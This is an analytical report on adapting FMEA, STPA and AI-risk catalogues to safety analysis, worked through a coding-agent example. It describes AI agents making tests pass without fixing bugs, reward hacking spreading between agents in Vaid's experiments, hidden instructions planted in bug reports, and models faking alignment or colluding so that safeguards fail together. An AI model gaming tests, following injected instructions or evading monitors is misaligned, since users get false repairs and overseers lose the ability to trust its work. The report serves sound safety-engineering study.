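Some critics would rather use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the text-to-image study in view two compared with FMEA. STPA treats safety as a control problem. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three AI systems. One was an early-warning model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For this model, the four steps of STPA are roughly as follows.

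1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the worst loss is the death of a baby, and one hazard is that a clinician makes the wrong diagnosis.
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The clinician uses the model's alerts to decide when to order a blood test.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, by asking whether each action could lead to a hazard if somebody takes it, omits it, mistimes it, or stops too soon or too late. Using the alert is unsafe if the clinician trusts an incorrect alarm.
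4. The analyst works out how that could happen. One possibility is that the clinician does not understand the reason for the alarm and orders the wrong test.

An audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable and miss this danger, which arises when a clinician misreads an imperfect alert. The diagram can also show a change of roles. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the model in effect controls the doctors.

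STPA does not examine the inside of the model. The people who built the three systems reported that they had little insight into or control over what their models had learned. Rismani and colleagues therefore limited the analysis to the processes of development and use, where people make decisions. The sepsis model is an easy case because it is a linear regression, a weighted sum that people can interpret. The text-to-image models in the same study were opaque, and none of the three systems was an agent like those that now write software.

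For the coding agent, an analyst using STPA would readily identify an unsafe control action: the release system installs a repair that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. In the fourth step, the analyst would look for reasons the agent might produce such a repair. STPA describes a controller by its decision rule and its picture of the world, but the analyst can't write down either one for a trained network. The example of the sorting program that output an empty list would be a helpful suggestion at this point, so the catalogues are still useful to an analyst who has given up FMEA.

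### Moving an entry to another level

Defenders of the substitution reply that whether an event is a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of the system, so an entry in the wrong column can be moved up or down a level until it fits. The broken vase is an effect at the level of the robot's route planner, but "knocks things over" is a failure mode of the whole robot. Similarly, in the lane-keeping example, the component measured accurately, but the result was a failure at the level of the car.

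Engineers do analyse AI systems at several levels. In a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues assessed safety at more than one level for a system that uses AI to align an aircraft with the runway. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, takes a similar approach with a method adapted from the chemical industry. The reply works well from the model upwards, because each level contains real items, such as the model, the product that contains it and the company that uses the product.

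Moving down a level does not work for a coding agent as it does for a relay. A relay's contacts are the level below it, and they can have a worksheet of their own. If the coding agent's failure mode is "makes the tests pass without correcting the bug", the row below it should identify a part of the network and how that part failed. Nobody can write that row unless somebody has split the network into meaningful parts, because its layers, neurons and weights do not trace back to specific requirements (also noted in 2023 slides from the aircraft-equipment maker Collins Aerospace).

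View two avoids this problem by naming a training step as the cause. A faulty reward is a reasonable entry, but it is an earlier event rather than a failure at a lower level of the system, so it belongs on the process worksheet, which covers the training steps. A relay factory can check its process worksheet against a worksheet for the relay itself, but a trained network has only the process worksheet.

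Moving to another level does not help with the two operating conditions either. Fog is not a failure of the model, the car or the company. It can enter the failure-mode column only indirectly, if the designers add an item whose function is to keep the car from driving itself in fog. The failure mode is then "does not hand control to the driver when visibility is poor". An engineer can test this failure mode, which comes from the new item's function rather than from the catalogue.

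## View four: use the catalogues to prompt and check an analysis, not to fill the column

Defenders of view four think the catalogues are most useful for finding what a worksheet lacks. They would build the worksheet by some other method and then check it against a catalogue. Without the entry about fog, for example, the analyst might never have thought of adding an item that hands control to the driver. An entry can remind an analyst of a problem whether it describes a cause, an effect or a condition such as fog, so the objections of view three are much weaker here.

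A catalogue can also be a useful reminder even if it is incomplete. If an analyst has forgotten that a stranger can hide instructions in a bug report, one entry about hidden instructions is enough to correct the mistake, whatever else the catalogue omits. An incomplete failure-mode column can mislead, because a reviewer will probably assume that the rows for an item cover all the ways it can fail.

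The analyst adds a row for any failure found using the catalogue, but first has to connect the catalogue entry with an item and its function. An item that matches no entry still gets its rows. In practice this view can look similar to view one, because both put some failures from a catalogue in the column.

### Precedents in medicine and EU regulation

Makers of medical devices already use lists in roughly this way. ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) requires them to identify a device's hazards both in normal use and when something has gone wrong, and an annex gives three tables of examples. One lists hazards such as leakage current, toxic chemicals and alarms. Another lists events and circumstances that can lead to harm, such as confusing instructions. The last traces six hazards through to the injury. In one of these, a patient carrying a static charge touches an infusion pump, the discharge disables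 the pump and its alarm, and the patient gets no insulin.

ISO calls its list of hazards "non-exhaustive" and adds that many sequences of events will be found only through systematic techniques. ISO confirmed this edition in March 2025, so the wording is current. The standard is a precedent for using a list that isn't presented as complete. However, ISO suggests using the examples early, together with a review of experience with similar devices, to compile an initial list of hazards, so the standard is not a precedent for leaving the list until last.

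The British and American companion for machine learning, BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), has three tables that correspond to ISO's. It explains that AI developers may need the help because people often foresee a device's risks from experience with similar devices, and that experience may not exist for AI. One of its examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

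BSI still lists the guide as current, but manufacturers now also have an international specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO (2026) published in June. The testing and certification organisation NSF reviewed it in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF thinks manufacturers could use the specification's 15 rows of example hazards as a benchmark for their own analysis, and points out that its catalogue of questions is explicitly not a checklist. The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so makers of a medical chatbot would have to look elsewhere for examples.

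The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, combines a fixed list with a search for other risks. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

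They must also list other risks that the model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To do this, they must consider incidents and near misses, among other information, and then decide which risks are systemic. When they test the model for an identified risk, some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected.

The four fixed risks are more than a reminder because they set a minimum. The code's annex of risk sources is closer to the catalogues. Its 37 entries, which the drafters also call "non-exhaustive", include "misalignment with human intent". The drafters treat misalignment as a possible source of loss of control, so they separate causes from consequences, which critics say Microsoft's taxonomy fails to do.

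### The procedure, tried on five entries

A team that adopts view four could work as follows.

1. Analyse the system with a structured method, such as functional FMEA or STPA, without looking at the catalogue. Save a dated copy of the result.
2. Take each catalogue entry and write down what it would mean for this system, before checking the worksheet.
3. Record whether the worksheet already had that failure, had part of it or missed it. If the entry does not apply, record why.
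4. Add each missed failure to the worksheet, with its cause and effect in the proper columns, and work out why the method did not find it.
5. Correct the method and apply it again to the whole system.

The idea of taking a second look at an analysis is well established. IEC (2019), in its guide to risk-assessment techniques, recommends using several methods and suggests challenging the results, for example by taking an adversary's point of view, to check for anything overlooked.

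Suppose the company with the coding agent starts with three items: the agent, the tests and the release system. It tries the Department of Defense's checklist on each and finds five failure modes:

- the agent produces no repair in the time allowed;
- the agent's repair works for only some inputs;
- the agent goes on editing after it has fixed the bug;
- the tests pass a program that still has the bug;
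- the release system installs a program before the tests have finished.

The company then turns to five subdomains from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*. The interpretations and results below are illustrative.

| Catalogue entry | What it would mean here | Already in the worksheet? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) | The agent cannot repair code in an unfamiliar programming language | Yes, as a missing or partial repair | None |
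| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values (7.1) | The agent writes code that recognises the tests and returns the answers they expect | Partly: the team had considered gaps in the tests, but not an agent that exploits them | Add the agent's behaviour as a failure mode, with hidden tests as a control |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) | Somebody hides instructions in a bug report and the agent follows them | No | Add bug reports as an item |
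| Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) | Reviewers approve repairs without reading them, because earlier ones were good | No | Add the reviewers' check as an item |
| Multi-agent risks (7.6) | Two agents working at the same time overwrite each other's repairs | Does not apply, because the company runs one agent at a time | Record the assumption |

Both complete misses occurred because the team listed only software as items, and left out what people send to the agent and how they check its work. Once the reviewers' check is an item, the team can apply the Department of Defense's checklist to it. From "failing to operate on time", the team can see that a reviewer might object to a repair after the release system has installed it. None of the five entries describes that failure, so a team that only copied the missing entries into the worksheet would not have found it.

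The row for reviewers also affects view one's estimate of 25 false repairs a month, which assumed that reviewers catch four in five. If they become complacent and catch only half, β rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.125 × 1,000, or about 63 a month.

A catalogue entry that matches a row in the worksheet is weaker evidence about the quality of the analysis than an entry that matches none. "Lack of capability or robustness" is so broad that almost any row about a bad repair would match it, so the team should write down how it interprets the entry before looking at the worksheet. The analysts may also have known about an entry beforehand. If they had all read about reward hacking, its appearance in the worksheet would reflect their reading, not the quality of the method. For the same reason, a team can't simply use its share of matches to estimate how many failures it has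 missed.

The work takes longer with a more detailed catalogue. At five minutes each, the repository's 1,725 risks would take about 144 hours. A team could start with the 24 subdomains and look further into any it has trouble interpreting. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, describe a tool that shows the risks, recorded incidents and governance documents for a subdomain side by side, and whose intended users include evaluators and auditors. They caution that each incident has only one risk domain, although many incidents span several. An analyst interested in overreliance might therefore also have to search under other headings.

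### What can the safety case claim?

After this work, the team could truthfully write in its safety case that it considered every failure listed in the catalogue, but not that it considered every possible failure. A reviewer can check the narrower claim by looking for a record of each entry. The team has to name the version it used, since the MIT repository has more than doubled in size since 2024. A complete set of records doesn't show that the team interpreted the entries well, but the reviewer can read the interpretations and disagree.

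The broad claim is false if there is even one failure that nobody thought of, and checking against the catalogue cannot reveal that failure. A small number of misses gives the claim some indirect support, because it suggests that the method works. Readers may mistake the narrow claim for the broad one, because twenty-four subdomains, ranging from toxic content to environmental harm, seem to cover everything.

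Assurance writers distinguish weaknesses in the system, which an FMEA row describes, from weaknesses in the safety argument, which they call defeaters. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in the safety case might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater starts with "unless" and names unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

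Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, found that defeaters are poorly documented, and designed a card with six headings. For the coding agent, a card against the broad claim could read as follows.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Unless the item list leaves out something that affects the agent's work. The check against the MIT subdomains found two such omissions |
| Who | A reliability engineer and a security engineer; none of the people who review repairs took part |
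| When | Before the first release, on version 1 of the worksheet |
| Where | The agent's inputs and the checks on its repairs |
| Why | The first item list contained only software. An omission could let false repairs reach customers |
| How | Add people and inputs to the list and repeat the analysis; look again if the company adds a tool or a second agent. Remaining risk: an omission that no later check reveals |

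The team could instead have written, "Unless there is a failure that nobody has thought of." That is always possible, but it applies to every safety case and gives nobody anything to investigate. Gohar and colleagues cite Rushby's argument that a challenge without a defined scope cannot be falsified. The card about the item list has a scope, and somebody could investigate it. The general doubt remains, so the team should either drop the broad claim or state that the doubt is unresolved.

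*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows how to handle a defeater that can be answered. The safety case writer places it next to the claim it threatens, justifies the choice of defeaters, and then tries to turn each one into an ordinary claim with evidence. Here the new claim might be that the item list includes everyone who supplies or checks the agent's work, and the evidence might be a walk through last month's repairs. A review by qualified people could justify the choice of defeaters, but a reader who distrusts the reviewers may suspect that they missed some, so the question of completeness also applies to the list of defeaters. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) observe that the search for defeaters has no set structure, and offer seven categories as a step towards one.

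The EU code similarly requires developers to justify why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The coding agent's safety case assumes that only one agent runs at a time, so one such condition would be several agents running at once.

### Do checklists anchor the analysts?

Critics of view four worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. A team that reads a list of 24 subdomains may think of variations on those 24 and then stop. IEC also warns that checklists "address what is already known or imagined", that fixed categories steer people's thinking in particular directions, and that a list can encourage box-ticking. It considers checklists of limited use in new situations with no relevant history, and many new AI systems have no such history.

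The experimental support for this is thin. IEC gives its warning as guidance and cites no experiment on checklists. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* (Emmons et al., 2018) reviews research relevant to aerospace projects and describes biases that persist across industries, experts and teams. That makes anchoring plausible, but it doesn't show that people overlook more with a checklist than without one. The closest experimental result IEC reports is that groups brainstorm fewer ideas than the same people working individually, partly because ideas in a group converge. It is unclear whether reading a list has the same effect as hearing a colleague's idea.

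Defenders reply that their procedure already allows for anchoring, because the team saves its own analysis before anyone opens the catalogue. They can also have the analysts work alone for part of the time, as IEC suggests for brainstorming. IEC finds that general prompts usually encourage more creativity than specific ones, which favours starting with phrases such as "failing to stop on time" and leaving specific cases, such as the boat that went round in circles, until later.

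This reply works less well for analysts who already know the catalogues, as many people in AI safety do. The team could include somebody who knows the product but not the catalogues, such as a support engineer who handles customer complaints. A company with enough analysts could also test the objection by giving half of them the catalogue at the start and the other half only at the end, then counting how many real failures each group found that were not in the catalogue. If anchoring is a serious problem, the group that started with the catalogue should find fewer.

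## Do the entries overlap, and are they of one size?

An experiment like that and every occurrence score depend on counting failures. Two analysts will get the same count only if they agree where one failure ends and the next begins. A relay's failures can be separated by which of its two duties it failed to perform, but the catalogues have no such rule. Their entries range from a single event to a whole field of research, and one event can fall under several entries.

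### Entries inside other entries

The boat that went round in circles is one entry in Krakovna's list. The taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues uses that whole list as its example of "reward hacking", and the MIT repository puts reward hacking in subdomain 7.1 together with goal misgeneralization.

| Scale | Possible worksheet row | What the row would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | A boat circles to hit the same reward blocks | One system on one task |
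| Class | Reward hacking | The 69 entries in the later copy of Krakovna's list |
| Subdomain | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and other misaligned behaviour; roughly 110 repository entries |
| Domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Six subdomains, with 26% of the repository's risks |

An analyst could therefore cover the same misbehaviour with one row or with dozens, and could cite a published catalogue for either choice.

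The smaller entries don't always fit inside the larger ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues define reward hacking as a failure of reinforcement-learning systems, so their definition leaves out the aircraft-landing program in Krakovna's list, which was an evolutionary algorithm. Other cases fit under two entries. The CoinRun agent could go under "distributional shifts" because it did not adapt when the coin moved. It would also be a case of "incomplete testing" if a developer had released it without trying other positions for the coin.

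Some entries in the MIT repository are nested inside others. Slattery and colleagues count a broad category such as "Privacy risks" as one risk, and a subcategory such as "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" as another. They also include successive versions of similar work as separate sources. For example, a 2021 preprint and a 2022 conference paper, both led by Weidinger, cover the same 13 subdomains. Including both is sensible in a reference library, where a reader may want to find both papers, but in a worksheet it would put one failure in several rows.

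The level of detail in a list of failures affects the occurrence scores. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the same 3,211 failed runs at three levels, with six parent categories, 11 child categories and 26 detailed labels. With six rows, the average row would cover about 535 failed runs, and with 26 it would cover about 124. On the coding agent's occurrence scale, where a score one point lower means half the rate, going from six rows to 26 would lower the average score by about two points, even though the agents had not changed.

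### How splitting a row changes its score

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company must act on any row whose risk priority number is above 200. The company scores occurrence by counting failures per 1,000 tasks and rounding up. In six of every 1,000 tasks, its coding agent makes the tests pass without correcting the bug, so the row scores 6 for occurrence. With 8 for severity and 7 for detection, the risk priority number is 8 × 6 × 7 = 336, so the company must act.

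A second analyst works from a more detailed catalogue and replaces this row with five:

- the agent writes code that recognises the tests;
- it edits a test;
- it turns a test off;
- it hides an error message;
- it exploits a bug in the program that runs the tests.

If the five tricks are equally common, each occurs 1.2 times in 1,000 tasks and has an occurrence score of 2. Each row then has a risk priority number of 8 × 2 × 7 = 112, so none reaches the threshold, even though customers still get six false repairs per 1,000 tasks. Adding the five risk priority numbers doesn't restore the original result, because they total 560.

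The halving scale makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. On that scale, a score of 6 means one task in 32. If five rows divide that equally, each trick would occur in one task in 160 and score about 4. Each row's risk priority number would then be 224, which is still above the threshold. With eight equal rows, each trick would occur in one task in 256 and score 3, and each row's number would be 168.

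Merging rows has the opposite effect. In view one's worksheet, the false repair scored 448 and the pointless question scored 18. An analyst could combine them as "does not do what the user wanted", keeping the worse severity and detection scores. If the two failures happen on different tasks, the merged row covers three tasks in eight, which rounds to an occurrence score of 10. Its risk priority number is 560, and the increase from 448 comes entirely from adding a failure that takes a minute of the user's time.

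In 2019, the joint handbook of the American and German carmakers (AIAG and VDA) replaced the product of the three scores with tables that the team uses to look up a high, medium or low action priority. This helps with severe failures because the tables give severity the most weight, so a low occurrence score can't offset it as easily. But occurrence still counts, so splitting a row can still give the resulting rows a lower priority.

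The criticality number is a better remedy because it can be added across rows. If β is 0.2 and the agent handles 1,000 reports, the single row gives 0.2 × 0.006 × 1,000 = 1.2 false repairs that reach customers. The five smaller rows give 0.24 each, which also totals 1.2. A company that compares this total with its threshold will reach the same decision however finely the analyst divides the failure.

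The sum is correct only if each false repair belongs to only one row. Suppose one of the six repairs edits a test and hides an error message. An analyst who counts it in both rows will have seven failures instead of six, and a total of 1.4. Company policy can fix splitting, but fixing overlap requires people to agree on which row each failure belongs to.

### Do people put the same failure in the same row?

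The MIT repository offers little evidence on whether different reviewers would classify its risks the same way. Slattery and colleagues had five people, each working individually, extract risks from the sources, and three people classify them. One reviewer classified each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. When the team was choosing which papers to include, two people screened the same 23 records and agreed on 21. The team gives no comparable figure for classifying the risks, so readers can't tell how often a second reviewer would have chosen a different subdomain.

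The team classified 1,390 of the 1,612 risks (86%) under the Causal Taxonomy. It found too little information to classify 135 others, and discarded 87 because they did not meet its definition of a risk. It classified 1,409 (87%) under the Domain Taxonomy. The domains overlap by design. AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, so the reviewer had to pick the more relevant one.

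Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a failure was intentional. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. The aircraft-landing program pursued exactly the goal it was given, but its designers did not expect the result. A reviewer who thinks about the program may label the failure intentional, while one who thinks about the designers may label it unintentional.

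Better evidence comes from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several AI agents work together, and has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Its developers worked from records of real runs. Six human experts took part, and the team refined the taxonomy through repeated comparisons of their labels. The reported agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

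κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

and

- p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree;
- p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance.

If two people agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The result shows that people can classify AI failures consistently if enough work goes into the definitions. It may overstate how well newcomers would do, because the team built up its agreement while developing the taxonomy. Most later work also relies on AI models to apply the labels. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST now organises 1,642 records from seven software frameworks. In the original validation, the AI annotator was 94% accurate, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). *Ask Your Advisor* also used MAST to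 label its own failed runs, with exact agreement on the main label in 87.5% of cases.

Other studies found less agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged several aspects of how agents worked together. On grounding, which covers problems such as stating a count without confirming it, their agreement was only 0.398 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people. *MAESTRO* (2026) asked AI judges why particular runs had failed and found that the judges may disagree on the details even with identical inputs and definitions. These studies asked different questions from MAST, so their results don't contradict it, but they show that an analyst can't assume a kappa of 0.88 for another list.

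A taxonomy that works well on one kind of system may fit another badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three observed failures to MAST. Two matched clearly. In the third, which had no clean match, agents settled on a midpoint when they should have estimated a probability independently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with a newer taxonomy for agents that keep their information private. Several of the newer failure modes map onto one MAST mode, some have no equivalent, and three MAST modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, cannot occur in such systems.

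Even with good definitions, one run can have several failures. *Ask Your Advisor* gives each failed run a main label and records any additional modes. An analyst who needs mode ratios would have to use only the main labels, which would leave out additional modes that may explain why the run failed.

### When one failure makes another more likely

A team that agreed on every label would still have a problem if the failures influenced one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested for such influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one deliberately wrong test, the same kind of trap that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write special code for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the agents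 ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 over three rounds, with a shared file that showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The system marked a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

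These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a team can change an occurrence score. Suppose an agent has n teammates, and each has an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round. The agent's own chance of cheating in the second round is

P = 0.94 · (1 − 0.93ⁿ) + 0.04 · 0.93ⁿ

where 0.93ⁿ is the probability that no teammate cheated.

| Agent's situation | Chance of cheating | Occurrence score on the coding agent's scale |
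|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7% | 7 |
| Three teammates | 22% | 9 |
| Fifteen teammates | 64% | 10 |

The estimate is probably too low for Vaid's teams, because 33% of their members cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had an empty file and had not read it.

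A safeguard that works for one agent can fail to protect the next. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat there also cheated. An analyst who considered one agent at a time would credit the reviewer with stopping nearly every cheat, and would leave the rejected code's effect on other agents out of the worksheet.

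The order of events also matters. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat kept cheating to 20% when the file did not label a cheat, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning when the file labelled the cheat as accepted. A single detection or protection score for "warnings from other agents" would hide this difference.

The effect has limits. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat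 in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often such a chain starts in ordinary use.

Training can also link failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in many other areas. A later study traced this to internal features that correlate with "evil" personas, which the models had learned from their original training text. Vaid cites several studies in which reward hacking spread from some tasks to unrelated ones, including Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). A worksheet might have separate rows for insecure code and for the other misbehaviour, even though one round of training produced both.

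### Protections that fail together

Shared causes matter most in the column for existing protection. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is one in ten, the same as for a single technique.

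They then examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems:

- training on human ratings;
- training on ratings from another AI;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model;
- debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, which changes a model's internal features;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals;
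- iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one.

For each technique, they asked whether it might fail under seven conditions. Their summary table gives the following counts.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
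| AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training produces broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

The last condition includes goal misgeneralization, so a problem that is the subject of a whole catalogue may also defeat six of the seven protections. Weak-to-strong generalization and training on AI ratings may fail under the same six conditions, so using both could add little protection. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the table marks only dangerous generalization as a weakness of both. Nobody yet knows whether developers can combine them in practice.

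Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and their counts come from argument, not experiments. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. They use "failure mode" to mean a condition under which a technique may fail. In an FMEA, such a condition would usually belong with fog among the operating conditions or causes. An analyst should therefore use their list to question the entries in the protection column, not to add rows.

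Suppose hidden tests and an AI reviewer each miss one in ten of the coding agent's false repairs. If their misses are independent, β is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose a tenth of each protection's misses come from a condition that defeats both, such as a bug report too vague for either to establish what the repair should do. Then β is 0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)², or about 0.018. If half of the misses have a shared cause, β is about 0.053, more than five times the original estimate.

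### Can engineers handle this as they do for hardware?

Defenders of the substitution can reply that hardware has the same problem. The estimate for the heated tank assumed that the thermal cut-out would almost always work when the relay stuck. That assumption is wrong if a current surge strong enough to weld the relay's contacts also welds the cut-out's contacts, as it might. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They do not expect the rows of an FMEA to reveal it, so they add a separate analysis, such as a fault tree, and look for anything the parts share, such as a power supply, a location or a manufacturer. If they find something, they can separate the parts or choose different designs.

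This is a good reply for anything an engineer can list. The shared file in Vaid's experiments is an ordinary component, and a company can change how it works. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance. Correcting the file afterwards helped less. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An analyst could enter the file as an item, as view two recommends, and use experiments like Vaid's to estimate how strongly one agent's failure affects the next.

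The reply is weaker for causes inside the model. An engineer can see from a drawing that two relays share a power supply, but there is no similar drawing of which behaviours depend on the same internal feature. Some failures also involve no faulty component. Slattery and colleagues cite an example from Hammond and colleagues (2025), in which driving models had learned either American or Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles. They blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear a path. *The Ineliminable Anchor* concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

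Using models from different developers is the closest equivalent to choosing different hardware designs. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest this could help, but Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A company that used a reviewer from a different developer would still have to test the agent and the reviewer together before multiplying their failure rates.

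## What can be proved about the incompleteness of such a list?

Even a catalogue whose entries were equally broad and never overlapped could leave something out. An analyst can prove what a gap would let through and what it would take to rule one out, but proving that a particular catalogue has a gap requires finding a failure that none of its entries describes.

### The covering argument

Let U be the set of all unacceptable behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of what the system did in one situation. Each row of the worksheet describes a subset of U, and R₁ to Rₙ stand for these subsets. The list is complete if every unacceptable behaviour falls under at least one row:

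U = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

Suppose a behaviour u belongs to U but to none of the rows. A model that does u and is otherwise acceptable will pass a check on every row, even if the checks are perfect. This assumes only that such a model can exist. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, assumes the same about neural networks in general, namely that a large enough network can change its behaviour on a few inputs and keep it the same everywhere else.

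For example, a toy agent looks after a database and, at each of two steps, can copy it to a backup (C), delete it (D) or wait (W). The agent has nine possible behaviours: CC, CD, CW, DC, DD, DW, WC, WD and WW. The owner does not want it to delete the database without copying it first, so U = {DC, DD, DW, WD}. An analyst who has read about a similar accident writes a single row, "deletes the database at the first step", which covers DC, DD and DW but not WD. An agent that waits and then deletes the database therefore passes the check and destroys the data.

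The analyst can close the gap by changing the row to "deletes the database before copying it". That row also covers every unacceptable behaviour in longer runs, even with 20 steps and about 3.5 billion possible behaviours. The number of behaviours therefore doesn't make a complete list hard to write. The analyst could write this row because the owner had defined U.

If the owner adds that each copy overwrites the previous one and that the agent must not copy twice, CC becomes unacceptable. The worksheet, which was provably complete, now has a gap, although the agent has not changed. Nine behaviours have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, and any of them could be U for some owner. Only a list that covers all nine behaviours would be complete for all these owners, and it would rule out every agent, including one that did nothing.

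### Why alignment has no agreed U

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that "human values" and "human intentions" do not refer to one fixed target. People disagree about them and change their minds, sometimes because of the AI systems they use. U can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work is harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related binding interaction, and then the same help might be unacceptable.

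A developer has to specify the target in advance, because waiting to see what causes harm does not solve the problem. Großmann warns that if people call a system misaligned whenever something goes wrong, misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation that nobody can test.

Safety engineers already disagree about how much to include. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, observes that the alignment literature concentrates on catastrophically dangerous misalignment. Safety assurance in general also covers physical, environmental and, increasingly, some psychological harm. A list could cover the catastrophes and still omit most of these other harms, so it matters who decides which hazards count.

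One proposal is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, which does not require everyone to share the same values. Großmann replies that somebody would then have to define a fair process. That is a reasonable objection to calling the problem solved, but an analyst only needs a written definition of U for the worksheet to cover, however people arrived at it. Großmann also accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as a set of approved actions.

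### The relay and the catch-all row

For a relay, an engineer can write the definition in a few lines. The controller commands the contacts to open or close. A set time later, they are open, closed or somewhere in between, with a resistance too high for closed contacts and too low for open ones. Two of the six combinations are correct and four are failures, so four rows are provably enough. The proof covers only the stated function, so the four rows would not include a relay that switched correctly but gave off poisonous fumes.

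An analyst can divide the coding agent's function in the same way. The rows "does not fix the bug", "leaves a test failing" and "changes something else that works" cover every departure from it. But "does not fix the bug" includes thousands of behaviours with different causes and remedies, while "fails to open" is definite enough to check with a meter. None of the three rows would cover an agent that fixed the bug and also published customers' passwords.

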